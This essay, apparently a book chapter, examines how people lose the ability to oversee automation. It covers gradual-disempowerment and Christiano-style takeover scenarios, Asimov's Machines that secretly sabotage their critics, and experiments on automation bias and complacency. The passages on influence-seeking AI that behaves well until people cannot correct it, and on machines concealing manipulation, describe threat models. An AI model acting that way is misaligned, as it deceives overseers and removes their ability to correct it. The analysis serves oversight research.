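A person can see that a machine is wrong and still be unable to do anything about it, like Vonnegut's machinists, who lost their position even though they still had their skill. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base an argument about whole societies on this problem. They think people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also because institutions need people in order to function. The second kind of influence is so ordinary that it is easy to overlook.

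In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee that people like because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. It also means that an official can use discretion or a soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did this work, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves.

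Their best historical evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens, who then take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The authors expect a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to behave in much the same way. But even an oil-rich autocracy needs people to staff its police and ministries, and the authors acknowledge that nobody has seen what would happen if a government could do without them.

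They expect competition to drive the change. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would decide more slowly than its rivals, and a country that relied on human administrators and soldiers might fall behind its neighbours. Politicians might keep their offices but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Anyone reviewing the systems' decisions might need more AI to do it.

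Skills may be lost through "anticipatory disinvestment." If people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train staff for it and students have less reason to learn it, even before the AI can do the work. The resulting shortage of trained people then makes automation more necessary. This could speed up the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, even if the forecast were wrong. If enough students avoided a profession because they expected AI to replace it, there would be too few qualified people whether or not the AI arrived.

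In the paper's milder predictions, people stay comfortable but lose most of their influence. In the most severe, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, people cannot meet their basic needs, and extinction becomes plausible. These predictions are conjecture about systems more capable than any the authors had seen.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar decline and explains why people might not recognise it. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured quickly. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a person than to help her find out what is true. A system that worked to reduce complaints about the police might learn to suppress them. For a time people would spot such failures and choose better measures. Eventually, he argues, the systems would become too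 complex for people to correct by their own reasoning, so people would use more machine learning for that too, again with a measurable goal. In the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, user approval is a small example of such a measure, since it is much easier to count than correct work.

People would really be getting richer for a while, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano also describes a more speculative danger, that training might produce some systems that seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to get it. Once people depended on automation too heavily to recover from many failures at once, those systems would have less reason to keep behaving. A war or cyberattack could set off the failures, or automated forces might ignore their generals' orders. He says he does not know how often training would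 produce such systems, and that any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people could not simply change their minds. Once they had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop them.

### Objections to the societal argument

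Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't be counted on to notice the problem and act together, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on influencing governments and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers.

They also reject the hope that governments, markets and culture will keep one another in check, because the influence these have on one another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Even a successful correction may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be less poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. These replies show that checks can fail, but not that all of them would fail together, and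 many governments did eventually restrict tobacco.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the theory leaves out conflict. He points out that every feedback in it makes the danger worse and that it treats people as onlookers. History suggests that workers resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform, since Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

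The 2025 paper already addresses part of this. It predicts that governments will use AI to anticipate and suppress unrest, and warns that if some countries held back, the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least power. Jedlička is right that the paper gives resistance little chance, and he makes a good case that a smooth decline is unlikely. But he grants that the machine-breakers had mostly short-lived effects. A movement could also win a great deal without preserving any ability to check AI's work. If unions secured a rule that a person must approve every decision, that person might still approve by habit.

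Another difficulty for the theory is that rich countries already support many people who do little paid work, including pensioners and severely disabled people. Governments do not seem to need these people in the way the theory requires. One possible answer is that they have relatives who work and vote, and that nearly everyone expects to grow old. Their treatment is therefore a poor guide to how people would be treated in a society that needed almost nobody's work.

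In the discussion under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a long, half-controlled decline would be unstable. If people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, and if they could no longer do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the decline might be brief, and wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

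Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, expected people to solve the problem of easily measured goals by default, since more capable AI could also improve human reasoning. Christiano's post contains a partial reply, because people would also have to choose these AI helpers by some measure. If they chose the ones that made them feel better informed, they might get persuasive advice and mistake it for an improvement in their own judgement. Shah's hope therefore depends on people keeping some way to tell whether the help has improved their judgement, such as checking predictions against later events.

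## The argument for trusting reliable machines and letting old skills go

Someone can accept Bainbridge's account of how operators lose their skills and still deny that the loss matters. People have handed skills over to tools and to one another for thousands of years, and they have mostly gained by it. On this view, an operator doesn't need to know how to run a plant by hand, just as a commuter doesn't need to know how to shoe a horse.

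### Thought as a limited supply

In a chapter on symbols in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking about ...". He was attacking the advice, common in speeches and school copybooks, that people should always think about what they are doing. According to *A review of Alfred North Whitehead’s “Introduction to Mathematics”* (2024), his sentence about civilisation is one of the most widely quoted in the book and foretold the rise of automation.

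Whitehead was writing about notation. A student who solves 3*x* + 5 = 20 subtracts 5 from both sides and divides by 3, without asking why either step is allowed. With the notation, she can skip reasoning that once took mathematicians effort and work on harder problems instead. Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and should be saved for decisive moments.

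Algebra is an easy case, though, because its rules do not change, mathematicians have proved them, and a student who doubts a step can go back and justify it. Whitehead gives a good reason to stop thinking about some operations, but his example does not help anyone decide which machines are safe to leave unchecked.

### Believing what one cannot check

People know most things by trusting someone else. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He might never manage to collect it for relativity, since he struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the physics.

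Hardwig argues that his belief in relativity is rational because he has good reasons to believe that physicists have done the work needed to justify it. His reasons add nothing to the evidence for the theory itself. If rational belief required first-hand evidence, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which seems absurd. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". For example, a patient who reads a little and then diagnoses herself is making a mistake, even if her doctor is not the best available.

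Willard (1990), in *Authority*, extends the point to public decisions. Officials depend on experts, who depend on experts in other fields, and demanding that everyone master everything is no solution. He also warns that deferring to authority cuts debate short.

Forster's Machine has an attendant for every part and nobody who understands the whole, and on this view the same is true of any airline or hospital. If a patient may rationally follow a doctor whose reasoning she cannot assess, a defender of machines will ask why she may not follow software with a better record. The defender would also think it sensible to monitor reliable software less closely.

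### What the saved effort buys

Defenders of AI in medicine respond to the fear of deskilling with the hope of "upskilling", meaning that working with AI will make doctors more competent or help them acquire more advanced abilities. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Felix Oettl and colleagues argue that deskilling becomes a real concern only when machines do whole tasks alone, which they think is far off. For now, they say, doctors learn by confirming or rejecting the software's suggestions. When software takes over whole tasks, they expect doctors to move on to complex procedures, talking with patients and supervising AI, much as mathematicians moved on to harder problems after calculators.

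They cite a study in which radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) used an AI tool to score lung disease on chest X-rays. With the tool, the residents made significantly fewer errors and agreed with one another 22% more, and they stayed alert to its mistakes. This is encouraging evidence about attention but weaker evidence about learning, because a trainee can score better with the tool and be no better without it.

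The evidence that AI frees time for better work is weaker. A trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties compared usual practice with two programs that draft consultation notes. Doctors using one program spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group, while the other program saved no significant time. Doctors using either program reported less exhaustion, which matters, but less time on paperwork does not necessarily mean more practice on difficult cases. Oettl and colleagues grade their review as Level V evidence, the class for expert opinion, and one of them sits on the board of a medical technology company.

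Oettl and colleagues write that the doctor's new job of validating AI demands deep medical knowledge, which raises a harder problem. If radiologists gain that knowledge by reading scans, they can't give up reading scans in order to supervise the software that reads them. Oettl and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty, since they consider trainees' failure to learn the basics a greater long-term threat than experienced doctors' loss of them.

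### When a human check does harm

Insisting on a human check can also cost lives. Take the hospital whose software gets 10 scans in 1,000 wrong and whose radiologist finds two of those errors. If she also overrules the software on three scans that it had read correctly, the final reports contain 11 errors, and they would have been more accurate without her. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the checker's catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Checking makes the results more accurate only if

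*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

As the machine improves, the left side of the formula shrinks. Suppose the software makes one error in 1,000 scans and the radiologist still catches 20% of its errors. She catches one error in every 5,000 scans, and a single mistaken correction among those 5,000 cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital would count a missed bleed as worse than a false alarm and might accept several false alarms to prevent one missed bleed.

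People who insist on deciding everything themselves also get tired. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a resource that runs down and needs time to recover. They imagine a military commander who can assess every current threat herself but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. If she refuses to delegate, she will begin to make small, unnoticed mistakes that may together cause deaths. She might instead let a machine shoot down incoming missiles and save her judgement for everything else. Wood and Rebera do not measure how many lives this would save.

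They also argue that the commander doesn't need to know how the machine works inside. An operator can learn to tell when a system is near its limits, just as an experienced animal handler can read an animal's signals without being a biologist. They think good judgement, formed by experience and character, can make up for much of the missing technical understanding. But by default they would leave an opaque system (one whose workings nobody can follow) unused unless it clearly improves matters, and they say that people with no idea what mistakes it might make should not deploy it.

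But judgement is a skill too. Wood and Rebera say that a veteran commander decides with less effort than a novice because she has more experience. Delegating routine decisions may leave her fresher for a crisis, but her successors may then lack that experience, as Bainbridge worried later operators would.

### Stories in which trust turns out well

In Naomi Kritzer's *Better Living Through Algorithms* (2023), an office worker named Linnea installs an app called Abelique because her boss insists. It chooses her clothes and meals, and other users phone to wake her or send her to bed. It also asks what she would like to do for her own sake. She mentions drawing, which she gave up at about ten, and it tells her to draw a dragon, however badly. A journalist later finds that university researchers built an AI, gave it the goal of making people happier and watched what happened. After spam gets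 into the app, Linnea starts to ignore it, and it asks less of her as she uses it less. She stops drawing for a while, then goes to a park to paint with another former user, without the app suggesting it.

The earring in Alexander's story leaves its wearer nothing to practise, whereas Kritzer's app, Abelique, decides what Linnea will draw but leaves the drawing to her. Kritzer also makes the app easy to quit. A bad lunch suggestion does little harm, and Linnea notices at once when a recorded advertisement replaces her morning call. Still, users followed the app for months without knowing who ran it, and their trust turned out well because Kritzer gave the researchers behind it good intentions.

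The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined trust on a much larger scale. His Culture novels describe a civilisation of thirty trillion people whose starships and habitats are run by AIs, the most powerful of which he calls Minds. According to his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), AIs have designed the AIs for nearly all of the Culture's history, and the ships do not need the people aboard, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Any citizen can call a vote, but a machine usually carries out the result. Banks thinks people hate to feel useless, so the Culture can adjust how much supervision a job involves to suit its members' wish to supervise, which means that human oversight mostly benefits the people doing it.

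According to *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis, Banks's liberal utopia has its dark places and perhaps the seeds of its own critique. One obvious problem is that people are safe because its AIs, the Minds, are kind, and they could do very little if the Minds were not. Banks explains this kindness by having designers make the AIs enjoy existence and want to understand things. The few that turn out badly must choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. But this assumes that the designers nearly always succeed.

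"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is a harder test because its machines seem to go wrong. In 2052, four Machines plan the world economy, and war and famine are over. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors, including steelworks that have produced 20,000 tons too much and a canal in Mexico that is two months late. He asks the manufacturer's head of research to check the Machines and learns that no human could. Mathematicians had built an artificial brain and used it to design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps they had the Machines. When Byerley shows a Machine the steel figures and asks what went wrong, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

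His regional deputies are not worried. The one in Shanghai says waste is below a tenth of one per cent, although in the early years it was nearer a thousandth of one per cent. Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, calls the Machine a convenience and says his people could manage without it, more slowly, but nobody in the story tries.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks nothing has failed. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. So they arrange small economic failures that cost their opponents their positions, and they conceal what they are doing because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds this horrible, since it means humanity has lost its say in its future. Calvin answers that humanity never had one, because it was always at the mercy of weather, war and economic forces it did not understand, and she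 suggests the change may be wonderful.

Her answer is a serious one, because dependence on the Machines should be compared with how people lived before, when they were never fully in control. But Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess based on long experience with robots. Good results, bad results and a refusal to explain all fit it equally well, so nothing the Machines do could prove her wrong. The Machines also remove from power the people most likely to challenge them.

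### Where the comparisons fail

Hardwig's argument requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that machines may not meet. A patient may rely on her doctor's opinion of a heart specialist, and the doctor may rely on colleagues, but someone in the chain can look at the heart tracing and judge the diagnosis. Byerley's chain ends with the head of research, who has no evidence either. Adding more believers would not help, because in Hardwig's account a layman's trust in an expert does not strengthen the case for what the expert says. By the same reasoning, a program's millions of satisfied users are not evidence that a particular answer is right.

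Lay people can also recognise a human expert without knowing who is right, by finding out who has studied the subject at length. Software lacks that sign, and a fluent answer from it may look like the product of long study when it is not.

A defender can reply that the chain of trust may end with someone who has tested the machine. An examiner who runs 5,000 scans with known findings through the software and counts its errors has evidence of how far to trust its next report, even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. This is a good reply wherever somebody can establish the right answers by other means, but it does not cover a forecast or an economic plan whose quality nobody can judge until it is too late.

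The comparison with calculators is weaker for machines that act. A calculator gives an answer with one correct value and does not act on it. Wood and Rebera describe a security program that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard decides what to do, he looks at the video, sees no weapon and leaves the person alone. If the program controls a weapon, the same error may kill someone, and the weapon may be too far from its operators for anyone to stop it.

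A calculator also has no goal. If a system pursues the wrong goal, its competence makes matters worse. It can have an excellent record as long as its goal and its owners' wishes happen to lead to the same actions, so its past success is weaker evidence about new situations than a calculator's would be. Calvin can be calm because Asimov built the right rule into his robots.

People trust others who have goals of their own. An employer cannot read her accountant's mind, but she can limit what he signs for, hire an auditor to check the books and dismiss him. Wood and Rebera propose similar limits for machines, such as restrictions on where and when they operate and cautious rules for what they may do. These limits reduce the damage from a wrong goal even if nobody has discovered it. But an auditor has to know accounting, and whoever sets a machine's limits needs some idea of how it might fail.

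### When unexamined trust is reasonable

Users can reasonably accept a machine's outputs without checking each one if the machine has a good track record, independent tests support that record, failures soon become obvious, and people can reverse the consequences.

A machine's track record has to come from similar work, and someone must have counted the errors, because mistakes don't always lead to complaints. The more harm an error does, the longer the record needs to be. If a machine makes no errors in *n* similar and independent cases, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n* (statisticians use this rule for 95% confidence). After 300 scans without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without an error.

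Independent testers need correct answers obtained without the machine, and they need to test again when the machine changes. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, so a new version can arrive before reviewers have finished with the old one. The good record then applies to a version that is no longer in use.

Fewer errors pile up when a failure is noticed quickly. A driver whose navigation app sends her down a closed road finds out within minutes, but someone whose pension software underestimates inflation may not find out until seventy. Reversing the consequences requires both repairing the harm and being able to stop using the machine.

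| Machine | Track record | Independent tests | Quick, visible failure | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Long | Anyone with paper or another calculator | Often | Usually |
| Software that looks for bleeding on scans | Good only if the hospital follows up its patients | Radiologists who read a sample without it | Sometimes; a small missed bleed may never come to light | Not always for the patient; for the hospital, only if staff can still read scans |
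| Kritzer's app | A few weeks for each user | A journalist, after months of use | Yes | Yes |
| Asimov's Machines | About a decade | None | No, since any error might be deliberate | Ngoma thinks so, but nobody has tried |

Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. A system that recommends films needs hardly any track record, because a bad film wastes only an evening, while a machine that controls a dam needs a great deal of testing, because a flood can't be undone.

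Letting an old skill go weakens two of these conditions. Testers need people who can find the right answer without the machine, and a hospital can't withdraw its software if nobody can do the work without it. Hardwig's argument therefore supports letting most people give up a skill, but not everyone. How many must keep it depends on what they are needed to do. A few dozen radiologists could test the software for a whole country, but they could not read all the country's scans if it failed.

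## Do people stop checking machines that are usually right?

A hospital that has a radiologist check its software relies on her to read the scans closely, as does anyone who uses her readings to test the software. In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure whether people in her position keep checking. They mostly used flight simulations on desktop computers, where they could control when the machine failed and count how many people noticed. People generally noticed fewer failures once they had a dependable aid. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether they were wrong to check less.

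### Failures planted in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions. Each person steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person had to catch. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

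After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant were finding substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. In a second arrangement, people had only to watch the systems. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The comparison is between steady and changing machines, so it does not show that people relax only when a machine is excellent. A steady machine gives its user few reasons to look again, and most software that an office or clinic buys is steady in this sense. The effect also seems to require manual tasks that compete with the automated one for a person's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reached the same conclusion from the studies published by 2010, and also found that both beginners and experts are prone to complacency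 and that simple practice does not remove it. Bainbridge worried about a different problem, in which an operator loses attention because almost nothing happens on the display, even if he has nothing else to do.

None of those participants worked without the routine, so the experiment could not show what people would have noticed on their own. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* and reported that people without an aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail, and the result looks less simple there.

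Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, a task that needed constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the map and gauges were always right.

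Each person faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction on six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table gives the average result per person.

| What the aid did | Events | People with the aid | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
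| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.92 followed | No instruction to follow |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

People without the aid noticed nearly all of the six events that it failed to flag, while people with it missed about two in five. (Skitka's report gives the aided group's response rate as 65% in its discussion, but its averages give 59%.) People with the aid also followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although checking the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

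Still, the people with the aid scored higher overall. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. The group without the aid would have scored higher if each event on which the aid failed had counted about twice as much as an ordinary one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap on the failures as cause for alarm about modern cockpits, which is fair if those are the events that matter. Missing an event can matter much more in flight than in a student experiment, because a crew that misses a failing engine may lose the aircraft.

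Participants underestimated the aid. They guessed afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. Responsibility seems to have mattered more. Those who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was strongest for following wrong instructions (0.66, where 1 is a perfect match). Skitka asked about responsibility after the flights, however, so some people may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

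### Is it a mistake to look less often?

The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so he should check each one according to how often it fails and how much harm a failure would do. For a very reliable machine, that may mean checking rarely. Even someone who follows this policy perfectly will miss some failures between checks. On this view, researchers may call a person complacent only after working out how often he should have checked and finding that he checked less.

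In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that went into its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button. To be certain of seeing every such event, a participant had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the eight flights. For someone with the aid, those 400 looks would have caught only four gauge events that the aid had not announced (the other two unannounced events concerned the map). Looking every 20 seconds would take 200 looks and catch about two of the four, so the other 200 looks would find about two more. A person who also had a joystick task that never stopped could reasonably decide that the extra looks were not worth the effort.

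This defence works better for missed events than for wrong instructions. When the aid told participants to press a button, they knew which gauge to check and that the gauge was always right. They only had to look when the aid gave an instruction, rather than 400 times. Afterwards, they estimated that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, so by their own estimate a quick look would have caught a mistake nearly one time in five. Yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. They may have formed that estimate late, or not cared much about the score. They may also have looked, seen that the gauge reading didn't match the instruction, and believed the aid anyway. The button presses alone don't show whether they looked.

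The aided group also did not visibly use the attention they saved on anything else. The joystick task was the obvious candidate, since it ran continuously, but their tracking was no better than the other group's, and they rated the work as equally difficult. Their gain came entirely from events that the aid announced correctly.

Moray and Inagaki's proposal needs a figure for how often a person should look, and *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply one. It describes a mathematical model that assigns penalties to the ways a person can divide attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, which weakens the claim that reliable machines need fewer looks. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model also showed that people with constant,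 highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. If growing trust had made them careless, they should have become less efficient, so this result counts against complacency as the reason for their poor detection. However, the best pattern depends on the penalties chosen for the model, and a larger penalty for missed failures could make the same people's monitoring look worse.

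### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made the more basic criticism that complacency is a label, not an explanation. They call it a folk model, an everyday notion that looks scientific because specialists use it. Saying that a pilot missed a warning because she was complacent replaces one description with another, without breaking it down into anything a researcher could measure. The claim also can't be disproved if the only sign of her complacency is the missed warning. People also apply the word to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than guess at their state of mind.

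The word "complacency" matters in practice because someone who blames a missed failure on it is likely to prescribe more vigilance. *The ironies of human factors*, by the same two writers, discusses the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software the pilots did not know existed pushed the aircraft into a dive. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots moving from earlier versions needed no extra training. Nobody can monitor a system they do not know exists, so an investigator who classed those crews with the inattentive students would have learned nothing useful.

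Defenders of such concepts have answered a similar charge against situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust. They say that researchers can measure these through behavior, bodily signals and self-reports, and can separate them from performance. For complacency, the 1993 experiment is probably the best answer. Parasuraman and colleagues specified when detection should get worse and counted detections. They could have found no difference, and they did find none when monitoring was the only task. Their result therefore has testable limits, which a folk model lacks.

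The experiment does not prove that a state of mind called complacency caused the misses, but a hospital manager can still act on its finding that people miss more of a steady machine's failures when they have other work to do. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is strongest against accident reports and managers' speeches, which often use the word "complacency" in place of facts.

### Supervising documents, code and loan files

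Participants in Skitka's experiment could resolve any doubt by glancing at gauges that were always right. Someone reviewing a contract or program written by AI rarely has such a quick check, and may have to read it line by line. If people skip a check that takes one second, they are unlikely to be more thorough with one that takes an hour, although a professional responsible for a contract has more to lose than a student earning course credit.

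Without a direct measure of quality, reviewers look for other signs of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence that a chatbot's answer was accurate. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. For coding agents, the paper reports early evidence that people usually rely on quick, habitual judgement and do not easily switch to slow, deliberate reasoning halfway through a task. Developers describe feeling distant from the code they have to review, which makes even simple faults hard to find.

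The paper also lists new names for what prolonged use may do to people, including "cognitive debt" and "cognitive surrender". Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies to these too. A person who accepts a wrong answer may have given up thinking, or may have reasonably relied on a source that is usually right. These terms become useful when researchers count something definite, such as how many wrong answers people accept when they could have checked, and compare those people with others who had no AI. Skitka did both using a simulated cockpit.

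Professional experience gives uneven protection against a machine's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from software significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms (breast X-rays) at every level of experience, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the software. But Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems the automation had failed to flag. These results may be compatible, because experts know enough to reject a bad suggestion when they consider it, but may also be quicker to assume there is nothing to check.

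Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, gives a similar explanation for bank staff. Experts judge work quickly by its pattern, so they pass an AI system's report before analysing it if it has the right structure, a plausible conclusion and a professional tone. The same article reports a survey of 230 people working in American banks. Automation bias was the most common answer, chosen by 34%, when they were asked which human factor most threatened their AI safety arrangements. The survey shows that bankers worry about the problem, but it doesn't measure whether their reviewers miss errors.

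A high approval rate for an AI agent's requests can come from careful or careless supervision. Suppose an agent asks a user for permission 200 times, and four requests are harmful. A perfect supervisor approves 196, or 98%, and someone who approves everything approves 100%. The two rates are almost the same, although the first person caught every harmful request and the second caught none. Interruptions are also ambiguous. A user who lets the agent run without asking, watches its progress and stops it when it goes wrong will approve very little, and may be supervising more closely than one who clicks "yes" every minute.

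### What happens when the output grows

Patrick Hall, who teaches business at George Washington University, gave American Banker a hypothetical example in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person needs 11 hours to verify them. His point was that checking can cancel the time saved. The reviewer would also fall behind quickly, because in a 40-hour week the agent could prepare 800 sets of documents and one person could verify fewer than four.

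If a bank's AI produces twice as many outputs and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers can check half of the outputs as carefully as before or spend half as long on each. The first option leaves the bank with a list of files that nobody has checked, while the second hides the loss of care because every file carries a reviewer's signature. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, the company behind the survey, says that people whose employer rewards them for speed will probably defer to the AI and say that its work looks good.

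The two choices also let different errors through. A reviewer who samples half the files misses errors of all kinds in the other half. A reviewer who skims them all catches a missing signature or an absurd interest rate, since these take seconds to see. She misses a plausible income figure that doesn't match the tax return, because checking it means opening a second document. Skimming may therefore find more errors in total but miss more of the errors that cause bad loans.

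### Where people do catch errors

People in the simulator experiments caught most failures when they had no other tasks or when they had no aid. People whose aid switched between low and high reliability also did better than people whose aid stayed at one level. These findings are of little help to a bank that wants reliable software and needs its staff to do other work, so researchers have tried to improve detection while leaving the aid in place.

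Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. The co-pilots helped monitor the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Some participants learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they must. A third group learned about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

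On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The second person, the word "Verify" and the rule that they must check made no difference. Only the explanation of the errors helped. People who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, but it did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce.

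This difference makes sense. Someone who knows that instructions can be wrong can check each one she receives, but when an aid fails to alert her to a problem, she has nothing specific to check and would have to keep scanning everything. AI that writes reports can fail in both ways. A reviewer can check a false statement against its source, but she has to think of a missing risk herself, so she is likely to be better at removing mistakes than at finding omissions.

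People also catch errors by changing the conditions of their work. *The ironies of human factors* describes a study of anaesthetic teams whose new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery was hard to use in its default setup. Before each operation, the teams spent a long time labelling channels and rearranging the display, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They called the rearranged display the "normal" screen. Laboratory experiments that fix the display and the tasks prevent this kind of adaptation, so they may make people seem worse at monitoring than they are at work.

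### When worse checking gives better results

Checking can get worse while results improve, and the following invented figures show how. Suppose that an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month with errors in 5% of them, and reviewers have a catch rate of 80%. There are 500 errors, the reviewers find 400, and 100 get through. The system then improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong. The reviewers relax, and their catch rate falls to 40%. Now there are 100 errors, they find 40, and 60 get through. For *N* outputs, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*,

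errors let through = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

The formula leaves out correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. The table shows what happens to the example as conditions change.

| Illustrative situation | Outputs | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, careful reviewers | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 100 |
| Better system, relaxed reviewers | 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 60 |
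| Better system, no reviewers | 10,000 | 1% | 0% | 100 |
| Better system, output doubles | 20,000 | 1% | 40% | 120 |
| Output doubles and reviewers check half as much of it | 20,000 | 1% | 20% | 160 |
| System falls back to its old error rate | 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 300 |

The third row is the best argument for relaxing. With a system five times better, the organisation could stop checking altogether and do no worse than it did at the start. A halved catch rate therefore doesn't mean that safety has halved.

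Higher volume can reverse the gain. With the better system and the relaxed reviewers, more errors get through than the original 100 once output exceeds about 16,700 documents a month. The improvement that makes a lower catch rate acceptable also encourages this growth, because an organisation is likely to produce more when its system gets better and cheaper. Each customer still faces a smaller risk per document than before. The extra errors mostly harm people who would not otherwise have had a document at all, and whether they are better off depends on what the document does for them.

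Total harm also grows if the 60 errors that now get through each do, on average, more than about 1.7 times as much harm as the original 100 did. This could happen because the organisation trusts the better system with more important work, or because the system no longer makes the crude mistakes that reviewers used to spot and the remaining errors look right, such as a plausible income figure. Similarly, Skitka's students did better overall but far worse on the events where the aid failed.

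The situation in the last row is the most dangerous because it can arise suddenly. A software update or an unfamiliar type of case can return the system to its old error rate. The reviewers have adapted to a system that is right 99 times in 100, so they let through three times as many errors as they did originally.

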